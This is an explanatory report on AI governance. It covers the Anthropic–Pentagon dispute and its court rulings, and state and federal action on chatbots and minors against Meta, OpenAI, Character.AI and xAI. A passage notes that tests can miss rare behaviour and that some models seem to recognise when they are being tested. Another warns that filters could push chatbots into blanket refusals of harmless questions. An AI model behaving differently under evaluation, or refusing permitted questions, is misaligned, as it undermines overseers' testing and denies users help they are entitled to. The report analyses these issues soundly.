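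A good argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management, and that a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software is available. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to that one.

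But "lawful" and "safe" are different standards. The law may allow a weapon that the supplier knows will often misidentify its targets, and the supplier has usually tested its model more than anyone else has. The Pentagon's position on surveillance is harder to understand. If it didn't want to do what Anthropic prohibited, the prohibition would have made little difference to it, unless it feared disputes over what counted as mass surveillance.

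### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 pm on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

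Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

The formal paperwork came later. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

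Anthropic expected the measures, if they stood, to cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
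|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, originally passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

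In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair process and that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk. The government had claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but dropped the argument once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

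The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment but does not protect its two limits. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. By June the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic's systems, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant under the 2018 law, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic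 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

The two courts also differed over how well a buyer's own tests protect it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, and a deployed model does not change. Lin noted that the government had not explained why this testing would miss a hidden fault. The appeals court answered that the Pentagon could not keep using old models forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new one through training. The concern is technically reasonable, but it applies equally to every company that trains a model for the Pentagon, because tests can miss rare behaviour and some models seem to recognise when they are being tested.

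Neither case is over. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier temporary order was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands until a court decides otherwise.

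### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the published terms allowed all lawful purposes, and they barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Such a term may make existing rules easier to enforce, but it adds few new restrictions on the Pentagon. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

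OpenAI relied more on technical control. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearance. In principle, this could protect people better than Anthropic's unenforceable promises, because OpenAI could notice a forbidden use and block it. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing about a competitor that had just won the business his company was losing, so his judgement needs independent support. Outsiders can't provide it without seeing the full contract and how the safety systems treat classified requests.

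Keeping its limits did Anthropic serious and well-documented harm, so its decision was far from a veto. Whether anyone is safer as a result depends on the suppliers that replaced it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that those suppliers would face the same choice, because under the majority's reading any supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks being labelled a national security threat.

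## What have courts and regulators changed?

Since 2024, parents, legislators and state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law on behalf of a state's residents, have tried to get safeguards for young users of products such as Instagram and ChatGPT. Unlike a hospital, which can refuse to buy software that lacks a safeguard, a 14-year-old cannot negotiate and can only accept the company's terms or stay away.

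### Changes made under pressure

Companies made most of the early changes before any court or law required them:

| Date | Change | Pressure at the time | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | Adam Raine's parents had sued a month earlier | No |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Several families had sued | No |
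| January 2026 | Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters | New Mexico's trial was about to start | No |
| January 2026 | X limits Grok's edits of real people | Regulators had begun to investigate | No |
| 6 August 2026 | A New Mexico judge bans romantic chatbot conversations with minors | The state had sued Meta | Yes, by court order |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Families' lawsuits were pending | No |
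| 27 August 2026 | A federal judge approves Meta's settlement with other states | A trial had begun | Yes, by consent |
| December 2026 | An EU ban on "nudification" apps begins to apply | | Yes, by law |

OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent's account is linked to the teenager's. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as image generation. OpenAI can also alert the parent if it detects signs that the teenager is in serious distress.

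Character.AI, which hosts chatbots that play characters, made the biggest change. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A year later, it announced that it would limit minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day and then end such chats for them. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the change.

In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to switch off teenagers' one-to-one chats with its AI characters. Meta's leaders had reportedly refused a very similar control in early 2024. In January 2026, the company said it would pause teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, but leave them its general AI assistant. Attorneys general had been asking for action for months. *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role Playing Feature* (2025), from Marshall's office,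 describes a coalition's May 2025 letter about personas that took part in sexual scenarios. The letter could not compel Meta to act, and Meta announced the pause about eight months later.

The dates suggest that legal pressure mattered, though companies might have made some of these changes anyway. A bigger weakness is that companies can reverse voluntary changes. About two weeks after it introduced parental controls, OpenAI announced that it would relax other restrictions on ChatGPT.

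### What New Mexico won

In March 2026, in the first of two stages in New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found that the company had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, which covers misleading statements and omissions. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them if it had. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

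In the second stage, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal category that covers things like smoke and polluted water. Meta's lawyers had argued that a court can make a polluting factory stop its emissions but cannot close it. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory and the harm to children as the pollution. According to the First Judicial District Court, Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The judge cut the state's proposed 15-year plan to five years and reduced the sum further because other social media companies share responsibility.

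The order also requires Meta, for five years, to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. Read literally, the order would make one flirtatious reply to a 15-year-old a breach. But the chatbot provisions include no test of compliance. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the new measures.

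Another clause bars Meta from discontinuing or weakening the minimum protections without the state's written agreement or a court order. The clause appears among the rules on sexual exploitation, so it may not cover everything in the judgment. Where it applies, a product manager who wants to loosen a protection for New Mexico's teenagers needs permission from outside the company. Biedscheid noted that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit, and the IAPP found that some of the court's restrictions match changes Meta had already made. It seems that Meta first improved its safeguards under pressure from the lawsuit and the court then made some of them hard to undo.

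The chatbot ban depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid concluded that federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect data from younger children to check their ages. He mostly adopted Meta's proposals, such as better software for estimating age, but called them "far from ideal or sufficient".

He also left autoplay and infinite scroll alone, although he found that they contributed to problematic use. Meta was the only company before the court, and he thought that restricting features its rivals could keep would damage it unreasonably. He was also concerned about conflicts with free-speech law and with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. The same worry about competitors helped keep OpenAI's text watermark unreleased.

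New Mexico had asked for an independent monitor, News From The States reported. A Meta compliance executive testified that a monitor would only slow the development of new child safety features (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*). Biedscheid instead required Meta to report on its own progress every six months. The reports go into the public case file, and either side can ask for a hearing about them. This is cheaper and quicker than using a monitor, but it relies on Meta's own account of its compliance.

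The order may not stand, as Meta said after the ruling that it would appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had said in April it might have to withdraw its platforms from New Mexico if the two sides found no workable solution, a statement Attorney General Raúl Torrez dismissed as a "PR stunt". According to New Mexico News Port, Meta asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to stop the state collecting the money during the appeal. If Meta posts a bond, the order's five-year term would pause during any appeal, so the obligations could run well past August 2031.

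### The settlement with the other states

Most other states had sued Meta together in federal court. A trial of four of those states' claims began in California on 18 August, the California Attorney General's office announced. Eight days later, Meta settled with four dozen states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). The settlement is a consent judgment, meaning Meta agreed to the terms and a court can enforce them like any other order. The judge approved it the next day, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

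| | New Mexico's order | The other states' settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic chats between chatbots and minors | Banned | No term in Meta's summary |
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day by default, unless a parent lifts it |
| Autoplay | Unchanged | Teenagers or their parents can turn it off |
| Length | Five years | Ten years for most terms |
| Who checks | Meta reports to the court | An independent auditor, for five years |
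| Money | $942 million, including the jury's penalty | About $12.7 billion, and up to $5.3 billion more on conditions |

Fortune (2026) reported the auditor's role. The settlement also blocks most use of the apps between midnight and 6 am and mutes most notifications during school hours. These limits on social media are stricter than those New Mexico obtained, which allow 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. But every safeguard in Meta's summary concerns Facebook and Instagram as social networks, so a teenager who has used up the two hours could still talk to a chatbot in another app.

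Lauren Rodriguez, the spokesperson for New Mexico's justice department, pointed to this difference when she told Searchlight New Mexico that the state had won "much stronger" terms, including the chatbot ban, and more than eight times as much money per resident. She was defending her boss's decision to sue alone, but the summary supports her claim about chatbots. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, objects to the settlement for another reason in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026). It argues that Meta still earns nearly all its money from advertising, and so profits from holding young people's attention.

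Half of the conditional $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and half on YouTube. Meta would pay each half only if that company adopts a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pays a matching sum. The condition gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals, and gives Meta a chance to avoid being the only company with strict limits.

State attorneys general are now turning their attention to AI chatbots. On the day of the Meta settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said chatbots "pose a comparable concern", according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Torrez was already preparing to sue an AI company over a chatbot that he said children had become emotionally attached to.

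### California's companion chatbot law

California did not wait for a court to decide how nuisance law applies to chatbots. Its Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that only do customer service, for example. As enacted, the law requires the operator to:

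- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human
- have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

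From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue. They can ask a court to order a change and can claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. If an operator left out the reminders for 50,000 minors, and each could show an injury from one violation, it would owe at least $50 million. The injuries would be hard to prove, because few people could trace a specific harm to a missing reminder.

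The law does not clearly prohibit some of the conduct that caused trouble at Meta. It restricts sexually explicit material but does not ban romance, so a chatbot that told a 13-year-old it loved her might comply. Its extra duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows a user's age, which gives a company a reason not to find out. New Mexico's order is better on both points because it bans romance and requires Meta to treat users it believes to be under 18 as minors until they prove otherwise.

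### Grok and the nudification ban

Regulators reacted within days to images in which Grok had undressed people. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later. The European Commission followed on 26 January. Thirty-five US state attorneys general sent xAI a letter of concern, according to a headline listed in *AG Chronicles* (2026).

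Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal images and protected people in Britain from them. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features, and can impose fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. If investigators obtained the warnings that X's safety staff reportedly gave managers, they would have much better evidence than outsiders do of who knew about the danger.

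Opening an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law. X introduced its first restrictions before Ofcom acted and announced broader ones in the same week that Ofcom and California began their inquiries. Public anger, advertisers' reactions and the threat of fines came at the same time, so nobody can say how much the regulators contributed to the changes.

The EU's ban on nudification apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, should have a more lasting effect. X limits the generation of new revealing images only where such images are illegal, so a new law should extend those limits to more users. A ban also takes the decision away from the product team, which can no longer weigh the harm against demand for the feature.

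### When a broken promise is deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a chatbot company without a law about AI, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in almost any business. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive.

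Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot never discusses methods of self-harm with teenagers. A manager then loosens the filter to reduce complaints, and the advertisement stays up. The FTC could compare what the company told parents with what the chatbot did, without having to prove that the new setting was unreasonable. The attorneys general did much the same in May 2025, comparing Meta's assurance that its AI was "safe and appropriate for all ages" with reports of sexual role-play. New Mexico's jury applied a similar idea under state law.

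The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it, as the FTC did with Facebook in 2019. In September 2025 the agency demanded information from seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, about how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The agency was conducting a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

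The FTC's 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are a more direct threat, but the agency can close an inquiry without action, and a company can contest any complaint that follows. OpenAI, for example, has promised to block launches over deception or personality problems. If it knowingly released a model that failed tests for those problems while still advertising the promise, the FTC could argue that it had misled customers. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to them, which is easier for a claim made to parents than for one in a technical post-mortem.

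Deception law has a gap because a company can comply by promising less. When Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training, it also reduced the risk that someone would later accuse it of breaking that commitment. Nothing suggests that this was its motive, but any company's lawyers could recommend vaguer promises to avoid such accusations.

### Do legal duties backfire?

Critics of such laws worry that companies will produce reports without protecting users, and the New Mexico trial provided some evidence for this. Meta regularly publishes reports on how much content breaks its rules. An expert witness explained that these reports reflect how well Meta detects problems, which may be very different from how often users encounter them. The judge found that the reports did not adequately inform the public of the risks.

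Meta's tips to police about suspected child exploitation had a similar problem. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit for internet crimes against children, testified that most were "junk tips". Officers needed a warrant to look at about 75% of them because nobody at Meta had reviewed them. A company can therefore send many reports and still leave the police to sort them.

The six-monthly reports could have the same problem, since Meta writes them. An outsider could check better by posing as a 15-year-old in 1,000 conversations with Meta's chatbots and counting those with romantic replies. If 1% of the conversations had them, the test would find about ten. The state has experience with this approach, because its case began when investigators created a profile for a fictitious teenage girl in 2023.

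Wrongly restricting adults is also a fair concern. In March 2024, Instagram had about 1.03 million adult users a month in New Mexico and 195,000 aged 13 to 17. If Meta's software recognised 90% of the teenagers and mistook 2% of the adults for minors, it would restrict about 176,000 teenagers and 20,600 adults, and miss 19,500 teenagers. Roughly one restricted account in ten would belong to an adult. Most of these adults would only be inconvenienced, because they could prove their age and the order requires an appeals process.

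Wrong blocks could do more harm when they limit what a chatbot will discuss. A teenager who asks how to turn down a pushy boyfriend needs an answer, but a filter built to stop every romantic exchange might block it. A company worried about claims under California's law could return to flat refusals whenever someone mentions suicide. Character.AI's solution was blunter still, since ending open-ended chats also took away harmless storytelling. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by restricting how a chatbot behaves, as New Mexico's ban on romantic interactions does, without restricting the subjects it can discuss.

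The third worry is that companies will learn from lawsuits not to write warnings down. New Mexico relied heavily on Meta's own research. In a 2019 test, Meta found that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers" were teenagers, and a 2018 report described features such as autoplay as "addictive-like". A company that had never investigated would have had fewer embarrassing documents to hand over.

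The strength of this incentive depends on whether the law requires proof of knowledge. New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", so internal warnings help the state prove its case. The older common-law version, which Biedscheid also applied, has no such requirement. He took the same approach to chatbots when he dismissed Meta's surprise at how people used them. Under that standard, a company that avoids looking for a danger can still be liable for it, and loses the chance to fix it before a court intervenes. Staff may still hesitate to put a concern in an email that a jury could read. Requiring companies to run specified tests and keep the results would help, because no individual employee would have to decide whether to create the record.
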